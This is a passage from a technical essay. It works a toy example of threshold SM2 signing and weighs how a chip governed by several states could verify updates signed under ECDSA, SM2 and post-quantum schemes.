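Here d is the private key and k is the nonce. To get r, the signer converts g^k to a number and adds the hash of the message. If w stands for 1/(1 + d), the equation becomes

s = w·k + r·(w − 1).

In this scheme, the holders can avoid ECDSA's problem of multiplying two secrets, w and k, by choosing the product u = w·k at random instead of choosing k. They then compute g^k as (g·PK)^u, which works because g·PK equals g^(1+d). The signature is u + r·(w − 1), a sum that the holders can build from separate parts, as in Schnorr.

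With the toy key, d is 9 and w is 10, because 10·10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Here w − 1 happens to equal d, so the holders can use their existing shares. Holders 1 and 3 have weighted shares of 7 and 2. They choose 5 and 3 as their parts of u.

The public value g·PK is 2·6 = 12. The holders publish 12^5 and 12^3, which leave remainders of 18 and 3 when divided by 23. The product of these remainders, 54, leaves 8. If the update's hash is 4, r is 4 + 8 = 12, or 1 on the 11-hour clock. Holder 1 responds with 5 + 1·7 = 12, which is also 1, and holder 3 responds with 3 + 1·2 = 5. The signature is r and the sum of the two responses, (1, 6).

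To check the signature, the chip adds 1 and 6 to get 7, then computes 2^6·6^7, which leaves a remainder of 8. Adding the hash gives 12, which is 1 on the clock and matches the signature's first number.

At real sizes, w − 1 would differ from the key, so the holders would need shares of w. They would get these through a single joint inversion when they create the key. The security proofs for FROST would not automatically apply, because SM2 adds the message's hash to the number from the nonce, whereas Schnorr hashes the two together. A threshold version of SM2 therefore needs its own proof that also covers overlapping sessions.

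### Two national algorithms on one chip

If the United States insists on ECDSA for now and China insists on SM2, the chip would have to verify both kinds of signature. Verifying an SM2 signature takes two scalar multiplications, as ECDSA does, but no modular inversion. A programmable coprocessor for 256-bit arithmetic could probably run both checks, but a circuit hardwired for P-256 could not run the SM2 check. The chip would also need the SM3 hash function and a second root key.

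The simplest arrangement gives each of five states a share of two keys, one for each algorithm. Any three states can sign an update, once with each key, and the chip requires both signatures. An attacker who broke one algorithm would still need three shares of the other key. But each government would have to run a foreign algorithm on its signing machines, and might want its own laboratories to certify the machines. An American validation certificate would not cover SM2 as an approved algorithm.

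If governments refused to use each other's algorithms, threshold signatures would lose their advantage in storage. Suppose two of the five states use SM2 and three use ECDSA. A 3-of-5 approval could then come from

- two SM2 states and one ECDSA state;
- one SM2 state and two ECDSA states;
- three ECDSA states.

To recognize all of these, the chip would need SM2 keys with thresholds of one and two, and ECDSA keys with thresholds of one, two and three. That makes five public keys, as many as if each state had its own. A list of the states' own keys, each labeled with its algorithm, would be simpler.

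Requiring post-quantum signatures could double the number of verifiers. If China chose its own post-quantum scheme and both governments wanted to keep a classical one, the chip would have to check ECDSA, SM2, ML-DSA and the new Chinese scheme. Designers would have to wait for China's choice or put the verifier for the new scheme in updatable firmware, where whoever controlled the boot key could remove it.
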